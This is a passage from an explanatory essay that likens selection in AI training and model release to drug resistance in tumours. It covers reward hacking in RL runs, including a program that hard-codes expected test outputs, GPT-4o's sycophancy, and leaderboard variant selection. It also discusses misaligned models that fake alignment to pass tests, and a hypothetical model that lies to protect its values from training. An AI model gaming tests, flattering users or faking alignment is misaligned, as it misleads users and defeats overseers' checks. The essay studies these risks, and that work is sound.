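A language model doesn't store the shares directly. It computes a number θ_i, called a logit, for each option and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = e^(θ_i) / Σ_j e^(θ_j). Strictly, the options are pieces of text, but it is simpler to give each kind of answer one logit. In logits, the replicator equation becomes

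dθ_i/dt = r_i − r̄.

The standard training rule, the *softmax policy gradient*, gives

dθ_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄).

The extra p_i appears because the model learns only from answers it writes. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the update for a single sampled answer. If the answer has advantage A and its kind has probability p, the logit for that kind rises by ηA(1 − p), where η is again the learning rate. Every other logit j falls by ηA·p_j, so the sum of the logits doesn't change. Averaging these updates over everything the model might write produces the factor p_i, because a rare kind of answer gets an update of nearly ηA when it is sampled but is seldom sampled.

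Here are both rules at the start of the example, where the average reward is 0.271:

| Kind of answer | Share | Logit change, replicator | Logit change, policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 0.900 | +0.029 | +0.0261 |
| Caught shortcut | 0.099 | −0.271 | −0.0268 |
| Missed shortcut | 0.001 | +0.729 | +0.0007 |

Under the replicator equation, the missed shortcut gains fastest. Under the policy gradient, honest attempts gain about 36 times as fast as the missed shortcut. Solving the equations for this example shows that the shortcut's share first falls to less than a fifth of its starting value, then grows. It eventually reaches half, but takes roughly a thousand times as long as under the replicator equation.

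In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) identified this slowness as a weakness of the policy gradient. They tested it on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the learner had nearly stopped playing tails, so the policy gradient was slow to bring it back. When they added a third option that always lost, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of Hedge, a method closely related to the replicator equation, stayed constant. To remedy this, they removed the factor p_i, which takes a one-line change to the training code.

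The factor also favours answers that are already common. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio under the replicator equation, but Rad and colleagues found that under GRPO the correct answer with the largest initial share eventually crowds out the other correct ones. A rare shortcut therefore can't overtake a common honest answer that passes just as often.

A thousandfold delay would make missed shortcuts nearly harmless, but it comes from a simplified model that treats each question separately. In a real model, all questions share the same weights, so updates from different questions can add up. The delay also depends on the training rule. Rad and colleagues show that the extra factor disappears if each step includes a particular penalty for moving away from the current probabilities, leaving the plain replicator equation.

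### Reward hacking in real training runs

Researchers have watched rare hacks take over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs, with more than 19 million answers, in which two small Qwen3 models worked on programming problems. Each run left one of two loopholes open:

- The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own.
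- The prompt showed some example tests, and a program could earn full reward by storing the expected outputs. One such program, for a problem about colouring a grid, returned 3, 6 and 580,986 for three particular grid sizes and 0 for every other size.

Deng and colleagues classed every answer as correct, hacking or other, and defined the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. In the runs with visible tests, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and stored outputs were much rarer, yet stored outputs came to dominate. One likely reason is that stored outputs pass every time, while a wrong program passes only by luck.

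The share of hacks before training poorly predicted the onset. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach it, and even runs with identical settings reached it at different times. This resembles Luria and Delbrück's cultures, where much depended on when a rare event first happened. The onset came earlier when models wrote more answers per question, as one would expect if a model has to find the hack by chance.

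Putting easy questions first also tended to make hacking emerge earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard questions for the end, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. The three-answer example is consistent with this, since a shortcut gains most where honest attempts usually fail.

They then built a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking from a few smaller runs. On eight training set-ups it had not seen, its error in the median onset averaged 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up. Using the simulator to choose the order of questions delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four ordinary orders. This allows about twice as much useful training before hacking dominates, but it does not close the loophole.

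These runs resemble a treated tumour in several ways. Each training step involved about 250 answers on average, many of them competing on the same question. The model samples its answers at random, with odds that earlier rewards have shifted. The score is a proxy, and the scoring rule is the same at every step.

The resemblance is weakest on inheritance. A resistant cell passes its mutation to its daughters but not normally to its neighbours. In reinforcement learning, training uses each answer to make a small change to the model's weights, then discards the answer. Those weights affect every other answer too, so a rewarded hack can make the model more likely to hack on questions where it never had before. Deng and colleagues' simulator therefore includes a term for how much a rewarded hack on one question raises hacking on others.

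### Random errors and consistent ones

No set of tests is perfect, so some wrong answers will always pass and some correct ones will fail. Rad and colleagues asked whether such errors only slow learning down or can reverse it. They define

J = (share of good answers that pass) − (share of bad answers that pass).

In their model of GRPO, bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, neither good nor bad answers are favored. When they trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on Python problems and added artificial errors to the scores, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. According to their model of GRPO, a poor test makes training take more computing time but doesn't change the final result, as long as J stays above zero.

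The three-answer example passes this check at the start but fails it after one round of plain selection. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and at the start only one shortcut in a hundred passes, so J is 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. The round removes the caught shortcut, and every remaining shortcut passes, so J falls to 0.30 − 1 = −0.70.

The calculation goes wrong because it treats all bad answers as equally likely to pass. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that pass rates can drift during training and that their equation gives only the direction at each moment. A low average error rate before training is therefore weak reassurance. If a test wrongly passes 1% of bad answers at random, no particular bad answer gets a lasting benefit. But if the 1% is always the same kind of answer, training will make that kind more common, as treatment does with resistant cells.

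### Training on the best of several answers

A simpler way to use a score is *best-of-k selection*. The model writes k answers to each question, a scoring rule picks the best one, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the chosen answers. Whether this makes a fault more common depends on how the fault correlates with the score.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers have some fault, and the highest-scoring of k answers is chosen. If faulty answers always score higher, the chosen answer is faulty whenever at least one of the k is, which happens 27% of the time for k = 3 and 81% for k = 16. If they always score lower, the chosen answer is faulty only when all k are, which happens 0.1% of the time for k = 3. If the score is unrelated to the fault, the rate stays at 10% for any k.

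Africa and Mani (2026) proved the general rule for selecting the highest-scoring of k answers in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. If the chance of a fault never falls as the score rises, increasing k can't make the fault rarer and may make it more common, because the highest of k scores tends to go up as k grows. If the chance never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

Africa and Mani work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and studied *consistency training*, which teaches a model to agree with itself across different samples or wordings. They made 108 deliberately faulty models from seven openly released ones with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each had one of four faults:

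- reward hacking;
- emergent misalignment, here caused by training on risky financial advice;
- sycophancy, here meaning that the model agrees with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem;
- a false association between restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and positive ratings.

They then applied seven methods in 602 runs. In five, the faulty model answers new questions and the researchers fine-tune it on some version of its own answers. One of these five keeps whichever of three answers the model assigns the highest probability. In another, the researchers ask the model to improve its first draft. The remaining two of the seven, ACT and BCT, train the model to respond to a question that contains a misleading cue as it would without the cue. ACT does this by matching the model's internal activity in the two cases, and BCT by matching its output.

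| Fault | Runs in which the fault became rarer | Average change, five self-labelling methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 points | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| False association | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually became rarer, while sycophancy usually became more common, though results varied a lot around the averages. ACT and BCT produced large drops, but Africa and Mani say that these two methods gain safety by losing ability. In their summary by method, models treated with ACT and BCT scored 28% and 26% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing would give 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. Some of the models' faults may have disappeared because the models had become less capable overall.

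The theory of best-of-k selection didn't explain most of these changes. In most cases, an answer's score gave little indication of whether it was faulty. In one case that Africa and Mani plotted, the rate of reward hacking stayed between 47% and 56% across score bands. They also varied k from 1 to 16 for reward hacking in one model. With k = 1 there is nothing to choose from, yet this gave the strongest or nearly the strongest reduction for all three methods they tested.

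As a further check, they fine-tuned models on the single answer that each model produced when it always took the most probable next piece of text. This lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points without any selection. They conclude that relabelling, or replacing the original training answers with the model's own, probably matters more than choosing among candidates. If so, most of the change falls in the Price equation's term for changes within variants, and little in the covariance term, which measures selection.

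Selection may still matter for sycophancy. Training on the single most probable answer changed it by −0.7 points, while four of the five self-labelling methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. But only one of those methods differed significantly from training on the most probable answer in a direct comparison. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grows because it is a stable habit that takes much the same form each time, while reward hacking takes many forms and breaks up more easily. Their evidence is that a small and a large model differed about ten times as much in their answers to the reward-hacking questions as to the sycophancy questions.

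Model size and earlier training changed the results. Reward hacking increased in all ten runs with 70-billion-weight models, by 23 points on average, though Africa and Mani call this exploratory. In Llama models with 8 billion weights, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base model and hardly changed in the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Each run had only one round, so the study can't show whether a small rise in sycophancy would compound over many rounds, the way resistance builds up in a tumour.

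### Whole policies or parts of one

A model's *policy* is the probability of every answer it could give to every possible question. Selection could act on whole policies, as a drug acts on whole cells. A successful policy would then spread with all its behavior, including behavior that was never tested. Or reward could strengthen only the habits that earned it and leave the rest of the policy unchanged.

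One model can contain several policies. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. After training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

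They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. The model almost always became Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. Training on B questions did the reverse. The B questions were the same questions, so in that sense the model could still do them, but the reward had selected a character that refused them.

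The same mathematics applies to a mixture of policies as to answers. If policy i has weight w_i and earns an average reward R_i, its logit changes at the rate w_i(R_i − R̄), where R̄ is the mixture's average reward. The weights of policies that earn less than the best one eventually shrink toward zero, however well those policies behave on questions outside the training set.

Barzdukas and colleagues also ran a version with repeated rounds of training. They labelled each question with a year from 2024 to 2027 and built three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first the model mostly used the 2024 policy. Training on 2025 questions made it use the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and further training on 2026 questions made it use the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Each round fixed the failure on that year's questions but not on the next year's,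 and accuracy on 2027 questions was zero throughout.

The researchers deliberately built these policies into the models, with explicit labels and names, and they describe the set-up as artificial. Their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select among whole policies, but not how often ordinary models contain such separate policies. Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks habits instead. In it, rewarding a hack on one question can raise hacking on others, an effect somewhere between strengthening a single habit and selecting a whole policy.

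The distinction would matter most for a model that could reason about its own training and wanted to keep its current values. Suppose such a model valued honesty and was asked a question where a lie would earn more reward than the truth. If training selected whole policies, the model's best chance of staying honest elsewhere would be to lie, because training would favor higher-scoring policies over one that told the truth. If training strengthened only the habits that earned reward, lying would make the model more likely to lie again, so it would do better to tell the truth and accept the lower score.

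## Choosing among checkpoints and release candidates

It is unsettled whether reward strengthens whole policies or single habits, but a developer who picks a model for release is selecting a whole model, so users get all its traits, including untested ones. Unlike in cancer treatment, the developer selects among perhaps a few dozen models instead of a billion cells, and often does so only once.

During a training run, developers save checkpoints at regular intervals, and the last one isn't always the best. They also train several versions from one starting point, using different data, rewards or settings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how companies test models on a public ranking site, describes the typical result as a set of candidates of similar overall quality, each ahead on different tasks. The developer's choice then depends on which score it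 trusts.

### What the best of several candidates gains

Suppose the candidates' scores follow a bell curve. The best of n candidates will on average score E_n standard deviations above the mean, where

E_n = ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz.

φ is the bell curve and Φ(z) is the chance that a candidate scores below z. The expression n φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) is the probability density for one of the n candidates scoring z while the other n − 1 score lower.

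The score is usually a proxy for a trait the developer wants. If their correlation is ρ, the trait (in standard deviations) equals ρ times the score plus a remainder unrelated to the score. Choosing by score doesn't change the remainder on average, so the expected gain in the trait is ρE_n.

The amount of selection can also be counted in bits. Picking one of two options takes one bit, one of four takes two, and one of n takes log₂ n.

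| Number of variants | Best score (standard deviations above the mean) | Gain in the trait if ρ = 0.5 | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 | 3.05 | 29.9 |

For a trait that varies along a bell curve, the best of a billion variants is only about three times as far above average as the best of 27. The number of variants matters far more for a rare trait that a variant either has or lacks, such as the T790M mutation in lung cancer. If one candidate in a thousand had a fault of this kind, a set of 27 would contain it only 2.7% of the time, while a large tumour nearly always contains a resistant cell.

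These are averages, and a single choice can go wrong. With 27 candidates and ρ = 0.5, the winner has about a 13% chance of having less of the wanted trait than the average candidate. The gain also shrinks when candidates resemble each other, as neighbouring checkpoints do. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the best one's lead over the mean is multiplied by √(1 − r), so r = 0.75 halves it.

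The value of ρ is rarely known, but Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*. They trained 48 small networks for each of several biological tasks, such as predicting the fitness of protein variants. They ranked the networks on validation data that resembled the training data, and again on data like what the networks would meet in use. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.77 to −0.10. If we treat these as values of ρ, choosing the best of 48 gains about 1.7 standard deviations at 0.77 and loses about 0.2 at −0.10.

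The negative value came from a task in which the networks trained on weak protein variants and were tested on variants fitter than any in training. The network that did best on the test was four times as wide as the one selected by validation score. A more precise validation score would not have helped, because the validation data contained no strong variants either.

Nagarsekar and colleagues also tried choosing networks by a measure of their internal activity. On a second protein task, this repeatedly selected networks in which nearly all units were inactive and the output hardly changed from one protein to the next. In all 20 repeats, these networks had a lower average error than those chosen by validation, but they were useless for ranking proteins. The networks were small, so the correlations don't carry over to language models. But the inactive networks clearly show that a filter can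 favour variants that pass it without doing the job.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

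Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprinted New York Times report, says that engineers made many versions of ChatGPT with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

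OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why no earlier check stopped the release. The company's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests in its release process measured sycophancy. It did test for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. Experienced staff also talked to each candidate, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

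The filter clearly missed the fault, but it is harder to say whether choosing among candidates also made it worse. In OpenAI's early assessment, sycophancy grew during training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Choosing among candidates applied weak selection pressure by comparison. If a handful means five, the best of them scores 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and the choice supplies 2.3 bits. OpenAI gave no sycophancy figures for the versions it rejected, so HH may have been more sycophantic than the others or about the same.

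The checks also overlapped with the training. User ratings helped to train the model, and user ratings and preferences then helped OpenAI decide whether it was good enough, so an answer that pleases a user without helping them does well both times. This resembles treating a tumour with two drugs when a single mutation can make its cells resistant to both. The staff who talked to the model applied a different kind of test, the only one in OpenAI's account that gave any warning.

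OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unreliable personality block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. These blocking rules are a separate filter from the choice of the best model. The two can conflict, because a company has a reason to doubt a vague objection to a model its users clearly prefer.

OpenAI withdrew the new version quickly because it still had the previous one. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, started the switch on Monday, and finished in about 24 hours. A developer can reload a discarded model exactly as it was, which a doctor can't do with the sensitive cells that a drug has killed.

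### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The GPT-4o candidates competed inside one company. Many companies also test theirs on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users ask a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into ratings. It gives each model i a strength β_i and sets the chance that i beats j at

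1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

The site rescales the strengths to look like chess ratings. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means 51.6%.

Singh and colleagues, many of them at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, found that companies were testing unreleased models there under code names. They collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They identified 27 variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 43 counting the image leaderboard. Google had 10. A company could see the private scores and release the best-scoring variant without the public ever learning how the others had scored.

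They proved that this inflates the published rating. If F(x) is the chance that one variant scores at most x, the chance that all N variants do so is F(x)^N. The expected score of the best therefore exceeds that of a single variant by

∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx,

which is positive whenever there are at least two variants and the scores vary at all.

The size of the gain depends on how much the variants' scores vary. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the arithmetic above, the first figure requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. So the simulation can show that a gain exists, but the size of that gain depends on how different the variants are assumed to be.

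LMArena, as the site's operators were then called, made this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which addressed an earlier version of the simulation. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical models gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappeared as new votes came in. That figure is plausible. After n votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 should be rated about 14 points too high. With only 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical models would be rated about 22 points too high, but after 9,000 more votes the winner's rating would be only about 2 points too high.

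Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Singh and colleagues' point is that a company free to choose between the two would publish 1,069. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, the ratings were 1,059 and 1,097.

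The gain from picking the best variant therefore has two parts, according to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the site's operators. Some of the winner's lead is luck, which fades with more votes, and some is real, because certain variants are better at winning votes. According to the note, the second part is not a problem, since helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

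This second part is the one that matters for resistance-like dynamics. A model that wins votes through a lasting habit is like a cancer cell with a resistance mutation, while a model with a lucky score is like a cell that survived because it happened to be resting. The habit is good news if it makes the answers better, but not if it only makes them more likeable.

There are signs that a model can win more votes without being better. The Llama 4 model that Meta tested on the site was customised to appeal to human voters and was not the version people could download. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They also added the downloadable version to the site.

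Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-weight model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data coming from the site. On 500 hard questions from the site, the share of contests they won against a small Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). LMArena objects that an AI judged the contests instead of human voters, so the result is little evidence about the site itself. The experiment also tested training, not choosing among variants, but it shows that a model can get much better at this sort of test without getting better at another.

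Both sides agree that companies may test many variants. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to any developer, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. It also says it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison thinks this misses the central complaint, since the company can still release the variant with the highest score and not disclose the rest. Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores, so they can't say whether Meta chose this way.

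The practice continues under somewhat stricter rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, lets developers test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately after at least 1,000 votes each. If the site tested a model before its release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses lucky scores, but the testing still favors variants with habits that win votes.

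### When the chosen model becomes a parent

Choosing once among 27 candidates can shift a trait only by a limited amount. Suppose a fault has a correlation of 0.2 with the score. The winner will on average have 0.4 standard deviations more of the fault than the typical candidate, which may be too little to notice. If the winner then becomes the starting point for 27 new candidates, which vary around it as widely as the first set did, the next winner will on average be 0.8 standard deviations above the typical original candidate. After five rounds the fault will have grown by 2 standard deviations, a level that only about one in 44 of the original candidates had. Seven rounds would supply 33 bits of selection, slightly more than picking one cell out of a billion.

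Even so, the fault grows by the same amount each round, not in leaps like the resistant share of a treated tumour. This is because each round starts from a single model, and the variants that aren't chosen are not developed further.

Whether a released model is the parent of the next depends on how the company trains its models. OpenAI says that each of its updates involves new post-training, which starts from a "pre-trained base model". Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after a model has learned from a large body of text. If successive updates start from the same base, a fault that post-training put into one version won't be in the starting weights of the next.

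The same description leaves three other ways for traits to pass on:

- The model trains on ideal answers that humans or existing models have written, so a model can pass on habits through its answers. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them models write.
- User ratings come from conversations with the released version. It determines which answers people get to rate, and those ratings help to train its successor.
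- Engineers test many small changes to the training process separately and combine them into one update. A change that raises user approval may stay in the recipe even if the weights are thrown away.

In the third way, the training recipe is what varies and survives, much as a breeder might keep a feeding method and not the animals. Testing changes to the recipe one at a time can miss harmful combinations. OpenAI said that each change in the April update had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

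Losing candidates can also help a developer improve its models. Arena shares conversations from its tests of unreleased models with the companies that made them, for that purpose. A company that tests 27 variants gets data from all 27, including the 26 it drops. Some of that data also predicts questions in later tests. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions Arena users sent to Cohere's models in December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January 2025. Surviving cancer cells get nothing comparable from the cells that die. If the score rewards a fault, the data from the rejected models will reward it as well.

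## Discarding models that fail an evaluation

A developer can also use a test to reject models instead of ranking them, releasing only those that pass. This resembles cancer treatment more than choosing the best of 27 candidates does, because a drug also kills some cells and leaves others alive. The worry is again that the models that pass are the ones whose faults the test misses.

According to an argument from March 2025, this worry applies much less to discarding models than to training them until they pass. It responds to the pessimistic view that a company that detects a dangerous fault must either stop developing AI, which is implausible, or train against the detector, which only teaches the model to hide the fault. The argument concerns *alignment*, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. A misaligned model may appear to behave well while pursuing other goals.

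### One test used in two ways

Suppose that a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model and that most of them don't work. A model trained on a random idea from the list has a 10% chance of being aligned. This is the base rate, the share of models with the wanted trait before any test. The developer also has a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. On average, 100 models would divide like this:

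| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

A developer who trains a model, discards it if it fails and tries another random idea will end up with one of the 18 models that pass. Nine of those are aligned, so the chance of getting an aligned model is 50%. The other nine are *false passes*, models that pass a test although they lack the trait it checks for.

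The first model to pass has a 0.5 chance of being aligned, however many models fail before it. The chance that k − 1 models fail and the next one is aligned and passes is 0.82^(k−1) × 0.09, and summing this over every k gives 0.09/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Suppose instead that the developer builds the test into training by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model fails. The argument assumes that for every misaligned model that fails, another misaligned model with almost the same weights passes, so gradient descent needs only a small change to turn a detectable fault into an undetectable one. If that happens every time, all 100 models pass but only 10 are aligned, so a pass leaves the chance of alignment at the base rate of 10%. This half of the argument admittedly can't be proved, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the path of training, whereas the 50% follows from the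 assumptions by arithmetic.

Choosing whom to give a prize can have the same structure. A donor wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and she tests people by asking them to translate one particular sentence. If she asks strangers in the street, the first to translate it probably does speak French. If she puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, the first passer-by can get a chatbot to translate it, so her test is no better than picking someone at random.

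Discarding models that fail the test leaves the developer with undetectable faults, much as a drug leaves a doctor with resistant cells. Before the test, one in ten misaligned models was undetectable, and afterwards all the remaining misaligned models are. But two differences keep this from developing as it does in a tumour. Every cancer cell that survives the drug is unwanted, whereas good models also pass the test, and the misaligned share falls from 90% to 50%. The undetectable models also don't multiply, because each new training run starts from scratch.

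### The price of starting again

With 18 passes in every 100 runs, a developer needs an average of about 5.6 runs per pass (1/0.18). But there is a 14% chance that the first ten models all fail, and a developer who wants a 90% chance of at least one pass has to plan for 12 runs.

Developers can afford to discard small models that fail, but not the largest ones. In a published reply to the March 2025 argument, hypothetical runs cost $10 billion each, so getting a model that passes would cost about $56 billion on average. According to the reply, a company probably wouldn't throw away more than a few such runs before giving up on the approach.

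If a company can afford only three runs, there is a 55% chance that all three models fail. It must then release nothing or release a failed model, which has only a 1 in 82 chance (1.2%) of being aligned. If the company's policy is to release the third model even when all three fail, its overall chance of ending up with an aligned model is 23%, more than twice the base rate. So even a small budget for retries is worth having, if the company would otherwise train on the test and the argument about the effects of doing so is correct.

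### Several tests, and weak ones

If a second test's errors are independent of the first's, it raises the chance that a passing model is aligned to 90%. Aligned models pass both tests 81% of the time and misaligned ones 1% of the time, so of 100 models, an average of 8.1 aligned and 0.9 misaligned ones pass. Getting one model that passes then takes an average of 11.1 runs, twice as many as with one test. A third independent test raises the chance to nearly 99% and the average number of runs to 13.6.

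If the two tests always give the same result, the second rejects nothing that passed the first, so this gain disappears and the chance that the model is aligned stays at 50%. If their results only partly overlap, the gain depends on how often a misaligned model that passed the first test also passes the second. If that chance is c and the second test still fails 10% of aligned models at random, the odds that a model is aligned after passing both tests are 0.9 to c.

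| Chance c that a misaligned model passes the second test after passing the first | Chance that a model passing both is aligned | Runs per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent tests) | 90% | 11.1 |
| 50% | 64% | 7.9 |
| 100% (every false pass repeats) | 47% | 5.8 |

In the last row, the second test does slight harm because it rejects only aligned models. Similarly, combining two drugs loses its benefit if a single mutation protects a cell against both. Two sets of typed questions could easily miss the same fault, for instance one that appears only when the model works for hours on its own.

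The 50% also depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The March 2025 argument includes this point, along with the conclusion that things still look bleak for anyone who believes such figures.

It adds that several decent, independent detectors could replace one very good detector. That is true, but it takes many runs when the base rate is this low. Suppose each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones. Passing seven independent tests of this kind would raise the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to 56%, and the developer would need about 118 runs to get one model through all seven. The developer would also have to find seven tests that don't share a weakness.

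### When training on the test is the better choice

The reply doesn't dispute the arithmetic. It disputes the assumption that the base rate stays at 10% whichever way the developer trains. Let A stand for "the model is aligned" and T for "the model passes the test". The odds o of something are its chance divided by the chance of the opposite, so a 10% chance has odds of 1/9. For any method of training, Bayes' rule gives

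o(A | T, training) = [P(T | A, training) / P(T | not A, training)] × o(A | training).

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. In the original example it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and 9 × 1/9 gives odds of 1, or 50%. Both factors on the right depend on the training method. To compare two methods, one divides the first method's odds by the second's, and the first is better only if

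(likelihood ratio 1 / likelihood ratio 2) × (base odds 1 / base odds 2) > 1.

Training on a test usually makes it less able to tell good models from bad, so the first fraction is below 1. But if the training also makes more models aligned, the second fraction is above 1 and may outweigh it. These are the base rates that training on the test would have to reach to match the 50% from discarding:

| Likelihood ratio after training on the test | Base rate needed |
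|---|---|
| 9 (the test is as good as before) | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 1 (the test is worthless) | 50% |
| 1/3 (misaligned models pass more often) | 75% |

Training that makes a test useless is therefore not a disaster if it also makes most models aligned. If a developer could guarantee a good property in every model, the test for that property would be useless because every model would pass, but the developer would still be better off.

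The timing of training on a test affects whether it could raise the base rate that much. The reply suggests that a model's values may become hard to change at some point, and that a weak model early in training may not yet be able to fake good behaviour. In its example, the developer restarts training until a weak early model answers yes to "are you aligned?" The developer then trains that model on material that is easy for honest models to learn and hard for dishonest ones, and penalises it whenever it denies being aligned. The finished model will almost certainly claim to be aligned, so asking it again is pointless, but it may be more likely to be aligned than one trained without these steps.

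The reply also disputes the assumption about neighbouring weights, arguing that the closeness of two sets of weights doesn't by itself determine which way training will go. Suppose the developer adds one unit of incentive to pass the test. If the rest of the loss already favours passing or failing by ten units among misaligned models, the extra unit changes little. If the rest of the loss barely favours either, the extra unit could push misaligned models from failing to passing, but the outcome still depends on whether an aligned model is also close by.

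Some tests are bad for both training and discarding models. For example, a developer might reward models for confessing very few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with small flaws will admit to them, while a misaligned one can admit nothing, so training on this test could lower the base rate of aligned models. Using the test only to discard models would also backfire. If 30% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned models pass, a model that passes has a 3.6% chance of being aligned, down from 10% before the test.

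Keeping a test out of training is also harder than it sounds. The ordinary loss already rewards many things related to alignment, and internet text may contain conversations in which someone asks an AI the questions the developer was saving for the final test.

Neither side measured any of these quantities, so the dispute depends on whether becoming aligned is the easiest way for a model to pass when training applies the pressure. The experiments on corrective fine-tuning described earlier give each side some support. Dubiński et al. found that mixing good data with bad produced models that did well on standard questions but badly on prompts resembling the bad data, as the March 2025 argument would lead one to expect. By contrast, He et al. got a lasting improvement by rewarding a model for recovering from the start of a bad answer. Both teams studied faults they had introduced themselves,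 in models that had no reason to deceive anyone.

### Failures that share a cause

The 50% figure is calculated as if each new idea had an independent 10% chance of working. But the ideas come from the same small community, often from the same people, and two runs may differ only in a few settings. A more realistic guess is that aligning a model is either fairly easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do.

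Suppose there is a 20% chance that the problem is easy and half of the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none do. The average base rate is still 10%, and the test is as accurate as before. But each failure now makes it more likely that the problem is hard.

| Run on which a model first passes | Chance that it is aligned |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50% |
| 2nd | 37% |
| 3rd | 25% |
| 6th | 6% |

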